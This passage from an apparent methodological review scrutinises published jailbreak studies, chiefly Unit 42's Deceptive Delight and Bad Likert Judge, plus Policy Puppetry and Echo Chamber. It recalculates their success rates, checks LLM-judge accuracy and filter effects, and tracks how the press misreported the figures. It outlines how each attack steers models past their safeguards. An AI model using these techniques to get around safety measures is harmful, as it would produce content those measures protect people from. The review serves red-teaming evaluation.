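SC Media gave the fullest account, but it also compared the 65% with Pillar Security's finding that about 20% of real-world jailbreak attempts succeed. Pillar's figure covers many techniques used against deployed systems, presumably with any filters they had, while Unit 42's covers models without filters, so the two figures don't show that Deceptive Delight is three times as effective as the average attack.

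ITPro's headline said the technique "lets hackers crack models in just three interactions", and its article referred to "popular LLMs", although Unit 42 had not identified any of the models. SecurityWeek's *‘Deceptive Delight’ Jailbreak Tricks Gen-AI by Embedding Unsafe Topics in Benign Narratives* described the attack as a conversation with "the chatbot", which suggests a finished product. It quoted the attention-span explanation at length without questioning it, and said the harmfulness score measures "exactly how harmful" the content is.

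Unit 42 put the missing information about disabling the filters in the summary at the top of its post, next to the paragraph on anonymity. It also wrote there that the technique "targets edge cases" and that most AI models are safe when people use them responsibly. None of the three articles included that reassurance, although SecurityWeek quoted Unit 42's prediction that language models will probably never be completely immune to jailbreaks.

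## Bad Likert Judge: Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, December 2024

At the end of December 2024, two months after Deceptive Delight, Unit 42 published a second named jailbreak. Bad Likert Judge uses a model's ability to grade how harmful a text is, and gets the model to illustrate its grades with examples, some of them harmful. *Bad Likert Judge* reports that the technique increased the success rate by "more than 60%" across six models, and that content filters greatly reduced the rate. The published averages contradict one another, but the paper includes enough detail to work out what most of them should have been.

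A Likert scale is a rating scale used in questionnaires, where 1 might mean "strongly disagree" and 5 "strongly agree". The scale in the jailbreak measures harmfulness instead of agreement, so SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak uses models’ evaluation skills against them* called it "Likert-like".

Unit 42 reasons that a model able to grade harmful text must have learned what makes text harmful, and that asking for this knowledge indirectly may not trigger a refusal. The first claim is plausible, but the firm tested neither claim. It did not check whether models that grade well are more vulnerable, or try an equally indirect request unrelated to grading.

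### The test

The test had 1,440 cases in eight categories: hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, indiscriminate weapons, illegal activities, malware, and system prompt leakage (getting a model to reveal its confidential system message). For the baseline, Unit 42 sent the same requests without the jailbreak. It ran the main test without content filters and later repeated the attack with them.

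Unit 42 called the models Model 1 to Model 6, withholding their names for the same reason as in October. It again reported sharing its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, but did not mention notifying the developers.

It is unclear whether 1,440 is the total number of cases for all six models or the number for each model. If it is the total, split equally, each model received 240 cases, or about 30 per category. A 90% success rate over 30 cases has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so small differences between categories could be due to chance.

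The attack also had more chances to succeed than the plain requests. It took at least two messages, and Unit 42 described adding one or two more when an answer was not harmful enough for the experiment. Unit 42 did not report how often it did this in the 1,440 cases, or whether it followed up on the plain requests. As with Deceptive Delight, some of the measured increase may therefore come from the extra messages.

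### Results by model and category

Averaged over all eight categories, the success rates were 81% on Model 1, 72% on Model 2, 73% on Model 3, 74% on Model 4, 32% on Model 5 and 77% on Model 6.

The technique failed to extract system prompts from five of the six models. Their success rates stayed at 0%, while Model 1's rose from 0% to 100%. Unit 42 explained that the five models gave relevant answers that were too generic to do harm. This failure makes sense, because a model can compose new hate speech from general knowledge, but an invented system prompt reveals nothing about the real one. Unit 42 did not report checking Model 1's output against its real instructions, so the 100% may reflect convincing inventions rather than leaks.

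Model 5 was the most resistant, though only on some subjects. The technique succeeded in 93% of hate cases and more than 75% of harassment cases, but only 11% of cases on illegal activities. For the model's overall average to be 32%, the rates for self-harm, sexual content, weapons and malware must have averaged about 20% at most. On Model 2, the rates for weapons and malware were both 88%. The two models therefore differ more on practical help to criminals than their averages of 32% and 72% suggest.

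Model 6 had the weakest safeguards. It complied with 59.4% of plain requests overall, and its rate was between 20% and 80% in every category except system prompts. The high baseline meant the technique could raise its attack success rate by less than it did on any other model.

Unit 42 concluded from the baselines that protection against harassment was weak on several models, since 20% to 60% of plain harassment requests succeeded on Models 3 to 6. The results also complicate Unit 42's conclusion from Deceptive Delight that most models have stronger safeguards on hate and sexual content. With Bad Likert Judge, hate was among the highest categories on Model 3 (90%) and the highest on Model 5 (93%), while sexual content reached 88% on Model 1 and 90% on Model 4. The two sets of models may differ, but safeguards that block a category of content under one technique evidently may not block it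 under another.

### Recalculating the average increase

Unit 42 gives the technique's average effect as an increase of "more than 60%" in the summary at the top of its post, but "over 75 percentage points" in the results section. The per-model results support the first figure if it is read as percentage points, and rule out the second.

The recalculation first drops the system-prompt category. Model 1 scored 100% in that category, so its average falls from 81% to (8 × 81 − 100) ÷ 7, or about 78%. The other models scored 0%, so their averages are multiplied by 8/7. Three of the results can be compared with Unit 42's charts, which show 77.7% for Model 1, 36.9% for Model 5 and 87.6% for Model 6. All three agree to within about half a point, so the charts evidently leave out system prompts, although Unit 42 did not mention this.

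The baselines for Models 1 to 5 can be calculated from the few categories in which plain requests succeeded. For Model 3, for example, plain requests succeeded 20% of the time for harassment, 6% for illegal activities and never in the other categories, which averages 3.7% over seven categories. The table uses chart values where known and recalculated figures otherwise.

| Model | Attack, all eight categories | Attack, without system prompts | Plain requests, without system prompts | Increase, in percentage points |
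|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 77.7% | 0% | 77.7 |
| 2 | 72% | 82.3% | 0.9% | 81.4 |
| 3 | 73% | 83.4% | 3.7% | 79.7 |
| 4 | 74% | 84.6% | 2.9% | 81.7 |
| 5 | 32% | 36.9% | 5.7% | 31.2 |
| 6 | 77% | 87.6% | 59.4% | 28.2 |
| Average | 68.2% | 75.4% | 12.1% | 63.3 |

The average increase is therefore about 63 percentage points, which fits "more than 60%" if that figure means percentage points. A 60% relative increase would raise the success rate only from 12% to 19%, whereas the technique made success about six times as likely.

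The figure of "over 75 percentage points" looks like the average success rate, 75.4%, mislabelled as an increase. It cannot be the average increase, because an average of 75 points across six models would require a combined increase of 450. Model 1 contributes 77.7, Model 6 contributes 28.2, and Model 5 can contribute at most its full 36.9, for a total of 142.8. The other three models would each have to rise by more than 100 points, which is impossible.

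Leaving out system prompts also raises the headline figure slightly. With all eight categories included, the average success rate is 68% against a baseline of just under 11%, an increase of about 58 points rather than the advertised 60. There is a case for treating system prompts separately, since leaking instructions is a different problem from writing harmful text. But the technique failed on that category in five of the six models, and the summary did not mention that the average excluded it.

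The increase was about 80 points for four models and about 30 for the other two, so none was close to the 63-point average. Model 5's increase was smaller because it often continued to refuse, and Model 6's was smaller because it had already been answering most of the requests without the technique.

### How reliable was the LLM judge?

A separate LLM judge decided which attempts had succeeded by grading answers from 1 to 3, on a scale unrelated to the one used in the attack. Refusals and answers with no harmful information received a 1, answers on the subject but without enough detail to be harmful received a 2, and answers with very specific information or detailed steps received a 3. Unit 42 did not state the threshold for success, but by these definitions only a 3 should count.

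The technique's measured success depends heavily on the threshold. In January 2025, Techopedia's *‘Bad Likert Judge’ AI Jailbreak Tricks Popular Chatbots* reported trying it on Gemini 1.5 Flash, ChatGPT 4o-mini and DeepSeek, and called it "100% effective on all three". But the article described the answers as moderate and general, and Gemini refused to write malicious code. Unit 42's judge would probably have given most of these answers a 2, which counts as a failure.

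For Deceptive Delight, Unit 42 had relied on other researchers' evidence that LLM judges work. This time it built a benchmark of answers graded by people and tested its own judge against their grades. The judge had an accuracy of 0.85. Of the answers it counted as successful jailbreaks, 85% really were (a precision of 0.85), and it found 83% of the real successes (a recall of 0.83).

Many jailbreak studies still omit this check. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) recommends reporting both measures and shows why by testing three small open models as judges on 596 human-labelled answers. Their precision ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, but recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Unit 42's judge looks good by comparison, although the firm did not identify the judge or give the size of the benchmark.

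The published figures also imply a false-alarm rate, the share of unsuccessful answers that the judge wrongly counted as successes. In a benchmark of 1,000 answers, all three figures fit if 474 answers were truly harmful:

- With a recall of 0.83, the judge finds 393 of the 474.
- With a precision of 0.85, those 393 are 85% of everything it counts as a success, so it counts 462 in all and 69 of them are false alarms.
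- The remaining 526 answers are harmless, so the false-alarm rate is 69 ÷ 526, or about 13%.
- The judge is right about 393 harmful and 457 harmless answers, 850 in total, which matches the accuracy of 0.85.

This is an approximation, because Unit 42 rounded the figures and averaged them over categories.

The 13% false-alarm rate cannot apply to plain refusals. If it did, the judge would have produced about 32 false alarms in Model 1's 240 cases, but that model had a baseline of 0% in all eight categories. Models 2 to 5 also had baselines of zero in most categories. The judge evidently recognised refusals almost perfectly, so its false alarms must have come mainly from answers that discussed the subject without giving harmful detail. For example, if half of the harmless answers in the benchmark were plain refusals, the false-alarm rate on the other half would be about 26%.

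As with Deceptive Delight, the judge's errors therefore probably affected the attack results much more than the baseline, because asking for examples of different grades is likely to produce many borderline answers. In the system-prompt category, five models gave relevant but generic answers and the judge counted none of them as successes, which is somewhat reassuring. But Unit 42 wrote separate grading guidelines for each category, so the judge may have been less accurate in the others.

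Two standard corrections for judge error give very different results here. Gao multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, which would reduce 75.4% to 64%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an older formula that also adds back the successes the judge missed:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

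With Unit 42's figures, this correction raises 75.4% to about 89%. The formula assumes that the judge's error rates were the same in the test as on the benchmark. The results show that they were not, since applying the correction to individual models gives Model 6 a success rate of 107% and Model 1 a baseline of −19%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes error rates measured once for a judge from those measured for each model, and notes that epidemiologists have long known not to apply this correction indiscriminately.

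Precision also depends on the share of attempts that succeed, so Unit 42's 0.85 does not carry over to other tests. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six existing judges on 330 answers, none of which were refusals. People had labelled only 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. One judge was right 85.5% of the time, nearly the same as Unit 42's, but its precision was only 64.7%. Its false-alarm rate works out at about 12%, also close to that of Unit 42's judge, but a larger share of the answers it judged were failures.

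Other evidence suggests that judges can do far worse on attacks than on the material used to validate them. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues collected more than 6,000 human labels on the results of five attack methods and found that four established judges performed only slightly better than chance. The researchers did not test Bad Likert Judge, and they labelled only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the easy refusals and made the task harder than Unit 42's. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that a judge with a benchmark score of 0.85 performed as well during the attack, especially as Unit 42 did not say whether the benchmark contained answers produced by its own technique.

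The main finding would hold even if the judge made many errors. If half of the apparent successes were false alarms, the success rate would still be about 38%, three times the uncorrected baseline. The exact size of the increase is much less certain.

### The filter test

Unit 42 tested content filters against Bad Likert Judge, which it had not done for Deceptive Delight. It repeated the attack with every filter available in the AI services it used set to the strongest level for both prompts and answers. Unit 42 reported that the filters reduced the attack's success rate by an average of "89.2 percentage points".

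That is impossible, because the highest average rate on any model before filtering was 87.6%. The figure must be a relative reduction, and SC Media reported it as one. On the recalculated average, the remaining success rate is:

75.4% × (1 − 0.892) ≈ 8%

This assumes that Unit 42 compared the overall averages before and after filtering. If it instead averaged the six models' individual reductions, the remaining rate could be anywhere from 4% to 9.5%. Unit 42 seems to have mistakenly reported an increase in percentage points as a percentage, and a percentage reduction as percentage points.

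Switching on the filters made more difference than choosing the best model, which is arguably the disclosure's most useful result for a company deploying a chatbot. Without filters, the attack succeeded 37% of the time against Model 5, the most resistant of the six. That is more than four times the filtered average of about 8%, which also gives a rough idea of how well the attack could work against a protected product.

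Unit 42 acknowledged that filters can block harmless requests, but its test included none, so it does not show how often this happens. In Unit 42's 2025 comparison of filters, one platform blocked 131 harmless prompts, including 95 maths questions and 25 requests to review code. A company whose filter blocked such requests would probably choose a weaker setting, which might let more jailbreaks through.

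Unit 42 also did not separate the effect of filtering prompts from that of filtering answers. In the 2025 study, prompt filters accounted for nearly all the attacks that filtering caught. The answer filters, tested separately on 123 jailbreak prompts, caught two harmful answers on one platform, one on another and none on the third, partly because the models had already refused many requests. If the same was true of Bad Likert Judge, most of the protection depended on recognising the attack from its wording, which an attacker could try to change. Unit 42 had developed the technique to get past the models' own safeguards and did not report adapting it to get past the filters.

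Even at a success rate of 8%, a persistent attacker could succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 57% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a filter that blocks a message once will often block it again. But Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety tests should report the chance of failure over repeated attempts instead of relying on a single refusal, and Unit 42 reported only an average.

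### Which figures the press repeated

Coverage of the disclosure passed on both of Unit 42's figures for the increase and two versions of the filter result:

| Outlet | Effect of the technique | Effect of filters |
|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News (2025) | Increase of more than 60% | 89.2 percentage points |
| Dark Reading | Increase of more than 60% | 89.2 percentage points |
| SC Media | Increase of more than 60% | 89.2% |
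| Techopedia | Increase of 75% | 89.2% |
| Hogan Lovells | Increase of 75% | 89.2% |
| PYMNTS | Increase of more than 60% | Not mentioned |

None of them pointed out that Unit 42's figures conflicted. Salminen and Swaroop's note for the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Cybersecurity researchers discover “Bad Likert Judge,” a new AI jailbreaking technique*, gave the incorrect 75% increase alongside the correct version of the filter result. Techopedia also wrongly gave the increase as 75%, though its list of main points correctly gave 75% as the average success rate. SC Media added an average success rate of 71.6%, which matches neither the 68% for all eight categories nor the 75% without system prompts.

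The headlines and summary lines focused on the attack. A repost, Kowatek's *New AI Jailbreak Method ‘Bad Likert Judge’ Boosts Attack Success Rates*, preserves a headline ending in "by Over 60%". The summary line of Dark Reading's *'Bad Likert Judge' Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails of OpenAI, Other Top LLMs* claimed that the technique makes "a successful cyberattack" 60% more likely. Unit 42 had measured whether chatbots produced forbidden text, not whether cyberattacks succeeded. The Dark Reading article, by Montalbano, reported the filter result in its last paragraph.

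Dark Reading and The Hacker News also listed the companies behind the six models, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, although Unit 42 wrote in its post that it had anonymized the models. Neither article gave a source for its list. Even if the lists are correct, they do not show which companies made Model 5 and Model 6, so Dark Reading's headline singled out OpenAI without evidence of how its model had performed.

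The filter result probably received little attention because of where Unit 42 put it. The summary at the top of the post gives the 60% increase but doesn't mention filters. The filter test appears in a section on mitigations, after the results for all six models, and again in the conclusion. The result's impossible unit may also have discouraged careful writers from featuring it. PYMNTS's *Unit 42 Warns Developers of Technique That Bypasses LLM Guardrails* drew its account of the research almost entirely from the summary. It reported that the technique could get past a model's safeguards, but not that filters already available to customers had stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that succeeded without them.

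## The two Unit 42 techniques in later tests

Few researchers have published tests of Deceptive Delight or Bad Likert Judge since the original experiments, and most of the available figures come from Unit 42 itself. In Unit 42's largest follow-up, a study of 17 consumer AI products, Bad Likert Judge succeeded in 45.9% of attempts to obtain harmful material. Wrapping the request in a story, an older technique that needs only one message, did better.

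### The study of 17 products

Unit 42 chose the products from Andreessen Horowitz's list of the top 50 generative AI websites and used the default model in each. The results apply to the products as of 10 November 2024. Unit 42 published Bad Likert Judge about seven weeks later, so developers could not have trained the tested models on a public description of it.

The researchers pursued eight goals. Five were safety goals: material on self-harm, malware, hateful content, indiscriminate weapons and criminal activity. The other three were leaks of the system prompt, the model's training data and personal information. The researchers used six single-turn strategies and two multi-turn ones, Bad Likert Judge and Microsoft's Crescendo. For each strategy they wrote five prompts and ran each one five times:

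5 prompts × 5 repeats × 17 products = 425 attempts per strategy and goal

The test covered eight strategies and eight goals, with 27,200 attempts in total. The products were accessible only through a web page, so the researchers entered the prompts by hand and also graded the answers themselves. Human grading avoids the errors of an LLM judge, but Unit 42 did not state how many people graded or how often they agreed. It also did not report a baseline of plain requests, so it is unclear how much of the 45.9% was due to the technique.

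| Strategy | Messages | Success rate on safety goals |
|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | One | 52.1% to 73.9%, depending on the goal |
| Role play | One | 48.5% to 69.9%, depending on the goal |
| Bad Likert Judge | Several | 45.9% on average |
| Crescendo | Several | 43.2% on average |
| "Do Anything Now" | One | 7.5% to 9.2%, depending on the goal |
| Repeated token | One | 0% |

Unit 42 described Bad Likert Judge's success rates as slightly higher than Crescendo's, but the gap of 2.7 percentage points could be due to chance. Each technique had 2,125 attempts on the safety goals. If those attempts were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points. It is larger because the attempts repeated the same five prompts.

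Bad Likert Judge extracted a system prompt in only 0.5% of attempts, or two of 425. In the original test, it had appeared to work every time on one of the six models.

### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks

Despite the results for storytelling and role play, Unit 42 says in its post's summary that multi-turn strategies are "generally more effective" on safety goals. On average, they did succeed more often, in 39.5% to 54.6% of attempts depending on the goal, compared with 20.7% to 28.3% for single-turn strategies.

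The single-turn average is low because it includes strategies that hardly worked. For criminal activity, the six strategies averaged 20.7%, so their rates add up to about 124 points. Storytelling and role play contributed at least 52.1 and 48.5 of those, which leaves an average of at most about 6% for the other four. One of the four was "Do Anything Now", the early ChatGPT jailbreak, whose decline Unit 42 attributed to better safety training against known attacks. Another, the repeated-token attack, is mainly a way to extract training data, so its zeros on the safety goals are unsurprising.

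Unit 42 admitted that its choice of strategies may have biased the comparison, because it tested a broad range of single-turn strategies but only the two multi-turn strategies it had found most effective. If it had also tested only the two best single-turn strategies, the result would have been reversed. Even on their least successful safety goals, storytelling and role play did better than Bad Likert Judge and Crescendo did on average. On malware, storytelling reached 73.9%, compared with 56.7% for Bad Likert Judge.

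Later comparisons have the same weakness. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, reported in 2026 that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time in a single turn and 24.68% over several turns. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.10% and 73.35%. In Cisco's full report, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) argue that single-turn rates alone are a poor basis for security decisions, partly because the two kinds of test rank models differently. The advice to test both is sound, but the size of the gap depends on which single-turn attacks the testers include. If those attacks are outdated, almost any multi-turn attack will look dangerous by comparison.

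### Three success rates for Bad Likert Judge

Unit 42's work gives three success rates for Bad Likert Judge, two of them recalculated from its published results:

| | Without filters | With the strongest filters | In consumer products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | About 75% | About 8% | 45.9% |
| Targets | Six unnamed models | The same six models | Default models of 17 unnamed products |
| Harmful subjects | Seven | Apparently the same seven | Five |
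| Grader | LLM judge | Apparently the same LLM judge | People |

The products may have run different models from the ones in the first test, so the figures don't show that the products' filters stopped about four in ten of the attacks that would have worked on the models alone. Without filters, the rates on individual models ranged from 37% to 88%, so products built on the more resistant models could have averaged 45.9% with no filters at all.

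The goals also differed. The original test covered harassment and sexual content, which the product study left out, and success rates varied widely by topic. The graders differed too, and people may have rejected vague answers that the LLM judge counted as successes.

Unit 42 had expected the products to have strong protections beyond their models' own training, but concluded from the results that all the products remained vulnerable. The results support that conclusion well. However, measuring how much the added protections contributed would have required testing the same models with and without them, which is hard to do from a public web page. The post also repeats the impossible claim that strong filters reduce the success rate by "89.2 percentage points", without correcting the unit.

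### The DeepSeek post

In January 2025, Unit 42 tried Deceptive Delight, Bad Likert Judge and Crescendo on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* reports "high bypass/jailbreak rates" but gives no figures. It describes seven scenarios, three for Bad Likert Judge and two for each of the others, and illustrates some of them with partly redacted screenshots. The only sign of a baseline is a screenshot of the model refusing a plain request for a phishing email.

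With Bad Likert Judge, the model's first answer about malware was a general overview that Unit 42 said an attacker could not have used directly. That answer would probably have counted as a failure on the original test's grading scale. The researchers then sent further prompts until the model produced code. Deceptive Delight produced a script that Unit 42 called "semi-rudimentary".

The target was a distilled model, meaning one trained on the outputs of another, usually larger model. DeepSeek made its distilled R1 models by training existing Llama and Qwen models on R1's answers. Unit 42 wrote that it had "no reason to believe" DeepSeek's web version would respond differently, but the web version ran a different model and may also have had content filters.

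Demonstrations like these are still useful. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their criticism of success rates, because finding one example of bad behaviour requires no measurement. The DeepSeek post is an existence proof that the three techniques could work on the model. It does not show how often they worked, or whether DeepSeek's models were weaker than others, since Unit 42 tested no other model for comparison. Deceptive Delight had already worked on all eight models in its original test.

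### Independent tests

The most informative independent evidence on Deceptive Delight comes from an academic study that does not use the name. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Anyone Can Jailbreak*, tested what they call a "narrative misdirection attack", which has the same form. They ran it on seven models with 15 tasks taken from the Crescendo paper, alongside Crescendo itself and a single request written in the voice of a novelist doing research:

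| Model | Narrative misdirection | Novelist's request | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Gemini | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Mistral | 100% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 86.7% | 66.7% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 73.3% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 73.3% | 66.7% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 81.9% | 54.3% | 31.4% |

These results support two of Unit 42's findings. The attack worked best with two harmless elements and one unsafe one. Two pleasant topics also gave the highest rate in Unit 42's test, though not by a significant margin. The novelist's request, which resembles storytelling and role play, did at least as well as Crescendo on every model.

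The increase from Unit 42's average of 64.6% to 81.9% is not evidence that models had become more vulnerable. Mustafa and colleagues report only the most successful version of their attack, while Unit 42 averaged over all of its versions. Mustafa and colleagues' tasks also included profanity, which models may treat more leniently than violence or weapons. Their results table doesn't show how often plain requests succeeded.

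The test had only 15 tasks, so each one counts for 6.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's 40% is six tasks, with a 95% margin of error from about 16% to 68%. Claude was clearly more resistant than the three models that complied every time, but 11 successes out of 15 are not reliably different from 15 out of 15. The researchers describe the work as mainly qualitative.

The main independent figures for Bad Likert Judge come from a vendor, Orq. Its *Three Red-Teaming Frameworks, One Judge Panel, 5,624 Attacks* compares its own testing tool with two rivals, Promptfoo and DeepTeam. Orq tested GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Medium on their own and as AI agents, with either a minimal system prompt or a "hardened" one with explicit instructions on what to refuse. DeepTeam's version of Bad Likert Judge succeeded 45% of the time on agents with the minimal prompt and 10% on those with the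 hardened one.

The 45% is close to the rate in Unit 42's product study only by coincidence. Orq tested whether attackers could hijack an agent's instructions, extract confidential information or trigger unauthorised actions, while Unit 42's safety goals concerned harmful text. The fall to 10% is more useful because it suggests that a better system prompt, which costs almost nothing, can stop many of these attacks. But a filter on the model that wrote DeepTeam's attacks blocked many of them before they reached a target, so the rate covers only the attacks that reached one.

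Other companies have built the techniques into testing products without publishing success rates:

- Keysight's *Camouflage & Distraction* reports that the company reproduced Deceptive Delight and also got it to work on Grok in a single request. Keysight added that version to its BreakingPoint test product in June 2025.
- Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* describes Bad Likert Judge as one of five attacks in a toolkit for testing AI agents. It follows a fixed script, whereas three of the others adapt to the target's replies. The documentation warns that no rule predicts which attack will work on a given target.
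- Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* lists an "ASR increase" of 40–60% for its Likert attack and 70–90% for Crescendo, without describing the tests behind them. According to Promptfoo's *Likert-based Jailbreaks Strategy*, the company adapted the technique to a single message and a two-point scale, so its figure would not be a replication even if the test were documented.

Evidence on the leading models of 2026 is indirect. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests, but used neither Unit 42 technique. Attacks in which a second model searched for a working prompt succeeded on 5% to 8.8% of the requests. Fixed disguises, including encodings and "Do Anything Now" role play, succeeded in at most 0.17% of attempts on the two models they were tested on. Bad Likert Judge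 also follows a fixed script in some tools, so it may do poorly on such models. However, it uses a conversation rather than a disguise, and Franco's results do not show whether that would make it more successful.

### When success rates can be compared

Two success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity, and illustrate the first with a medical trial. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that does not show the new treatment is better. Jailbreak studies have a similar problem when they compare the best of many attempts with a single attempt.

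The order of the results can change as well as their size. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of attempts, two of their eight jailbreaks swapped places in the ranking. Unit 42's rates for Bad Likert Judge don't have this problem because they are all averages over individual attempts, but they differ in their targets, goals and graders.

Researchers have worked on the accuracy of graders for several years. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) criticised earlier automatic graders for giving credit to any answer that contained toxic content or lacked an explicit refusal. The benchmark's own grader puts more weight on how useful the answer would be to someone with a harmful purpose. Stricter grading has since lowered some well-known results:

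- *GuidedBench* (2025) reviewed 35 jailbreak methods and gave its grader specific guidelines for each harmful question. Some methods with claimed success rates above 90% reached at most 30.2%.
- *JADES* (2025) splits each harmful question into parts, grades the answer to each part and combines the scores according to their importance. It agreed with human graders on 98.5% of 400 test cases. One attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 93% to 69%.

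Unit 42's graders were stricter than the ones StrongREJECT criticised, because they required detail as well as the absence of a refusal. Unit 42's success rates might therefore fall less under these newer methods, but checking this would require access to the answers so they could be regraded.

Chouldechova and colleagues also give a formula for how a judge's errors distort a measured rate:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

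Suppose two techniques each succeed half the time, and the judge correctly identifies 83% of the successes from each. If it also counts 13% of one technique's failures as successes and 26% of the other's, the measured success rates will be 48% and 54.5%. Bad Likert Judge probably elicits borderline answers, which could inflate its measured rate in this way.

Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Orq graded every attack twice, once with the testing tool's own judge and once with a panel of three other models. The tools' own judges found between 0.86 and 2.47 times as many successes as the panel, so a 20% success rate according to the panel could appear as anything from 17% to 49%. DeepTeam's attacks ranked first according to its own judge and last according to the panel. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) proposes an independent check on the verdicts of automated testing tools. The grading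 method matters as well as the underlying model. Mu ran several published grading methods on the same judge model and found substantial differences in how well they agreed with people.

Even with a panel of judges, the measured success rate depends on how many must agree. Franco used five judges from different developers and counted an attack as successful when at least four agreed. On the attacks that all three models faced, this gave Opus 4.8 a success rate of 5.76%. The rate would have been 10.39% with one vote required and 1.37% with all five. The most vulnerable of the three models was Opus 4.8 at a threshold of one or two votes and Fable 5.1 at three or more.

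Promptfoo sets out similar requirements in *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, which identifies the number of attempts, the set of prompts and the judge as the three things that determine what a rate means. Promptfoo's own list of percentages does not meet these requirements. Chouldechova and colleagues add that testers should report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each technique. They warn that readers usually cannot correct a flawed comparison afterwards unless the testers recorded individual results. Unit 42 published averages for both techniques and one overall accuracy figure for the judge it used to test Bad Likert Judge.

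## Policy Puppetry and Echo Chamber: two broader claims of 2025

Unit 42 had reported average success rates on unnamed models and written that most AI models are safe when people use them responsibly. In 2025 two smaller security firms made broader claims. HiddenLayer announced a "universal" bypass for all major models in April. It gave good reason to think that one text could work on many models, but it published no measurements. NeuralTrust reported success rates above 90% in June, but its own later test on harder tasks produced a rate of 45%.

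### Policy Puppetry: HiddenLayer, April 2025

In Policy Puppetry, an attacker words a harmful request so that the model takes it for a policy it has to follow. McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, call a jailbreak universal if it can extract any kind of harmful content from a particular model, and transferable if it can extract particular harmful content from any model. They claim theirs is both, and that a single prompt can get "practically any form of harmful content" from all major models.

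The post lists 21 models from eight companies:

| Company | Worked unchanged | Worked "with minor adjustments" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 Preview, GPT-4.1 | o1, o3-mini |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview |
| Microsoft | Copilot | |
| Meta | Three Llama 3 models, two Llama 4 models | |
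| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 72B | |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x22B | |

Each entry in the original list says only "Yes". HiddenLayer gave no success rate, number of attempts, baseline or judge, so a "Yes" could mean one success in one attempt or one in fifty. Screenshots show harmful answers from seven of the 21 models. HiddenLayer recommends a further disguise for the most dangerous requests because it gave "more consistent results", which implies the basic version sometimes failed.

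There is even less evidence that the technique works on any subject. The post includes four sample requests, on a biological agent, uranium, a bomb and an illegal drug. It also claims success on self-harm but includes no sample request for it. With some changes, the technique could also extract system prompts, though not from the more advanced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

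HiddenLayer's wording varied as well. The original summary claimed success on "all major frontier AI models", while a companion post, which calls the technique "Prompt Puppetry", claimed it on "nearly all". The same post then describes the attack as working against "any underlying model" and warns that "anyone with a keyboard can now ask how to enrich uranium". People could already ask that, and HiddenLayer did not report checking whether the models' answers were accurate.

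The best evidence for HiddenLayer's claim is that the same text reportedly worked unchanged on 18 models from all eight companies, whereas Russinovich had strengthened the wording of Skeleton Key for models that resisted it. TechSpective's *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM’s Safeguards* (2025) drew a similar contrast with earlier attacks that relied on weaknesses of particular models. If companies with different training methods produced models with the same weakness, something their methods share probably caused it. HiddenLayer also published its template, so outsiders could check the claim on named models, which Unit 42's readers could not do.

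Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, compared their own attacks with the published Policy Puppetry template. They tested it on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two reasoning models that OpenAI released for download in August 2025, using requests from five benchmarks with 1,883 harmful questions in total. The template's success rate was mostly between 1% and 11%, but it reached about 28% on HarmBench. Plain requests almost never succeeded. The paper's text describes the template's success rates as below 10%, which its table contradicts.

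The template did better on three smaller open models. Chen and colleagues report harm scores, which run from 0% for a refusal to 100% for the most specific and harmful answers. The smaller models averaged 16% to 41% depending on the model and benchmark, compared with at most 12% for the two OpenAI models. The comparison doesn't include plain requests to the smaller models, so it is unclear how much of the harm the technique caused.

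These results count against the claim that the attack works on any model without the attacker knowing which one it is, though they do not refute HiddenLayer's April list, which included none of the five models. HiddenLayer had warned that some reasoning models needed adjustments. An attacker who adapted the text to gpt-oss might well have done better, but an attack that needs adapting is not the "point-and-shoot approach" HiddenLayer described.

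### Echo Chamber: NeuralTrust, June 2025

Echo Chamber starts a conversation with harmless-looking hints and gets the model to build on its own earlier answers until they become harmful. NeuralTrust's *Echo Chamber* (2025), published on 23 June, gives success rates for eight categories:

| Category | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sexism, violence, hate speech, pornography | Above 90% |
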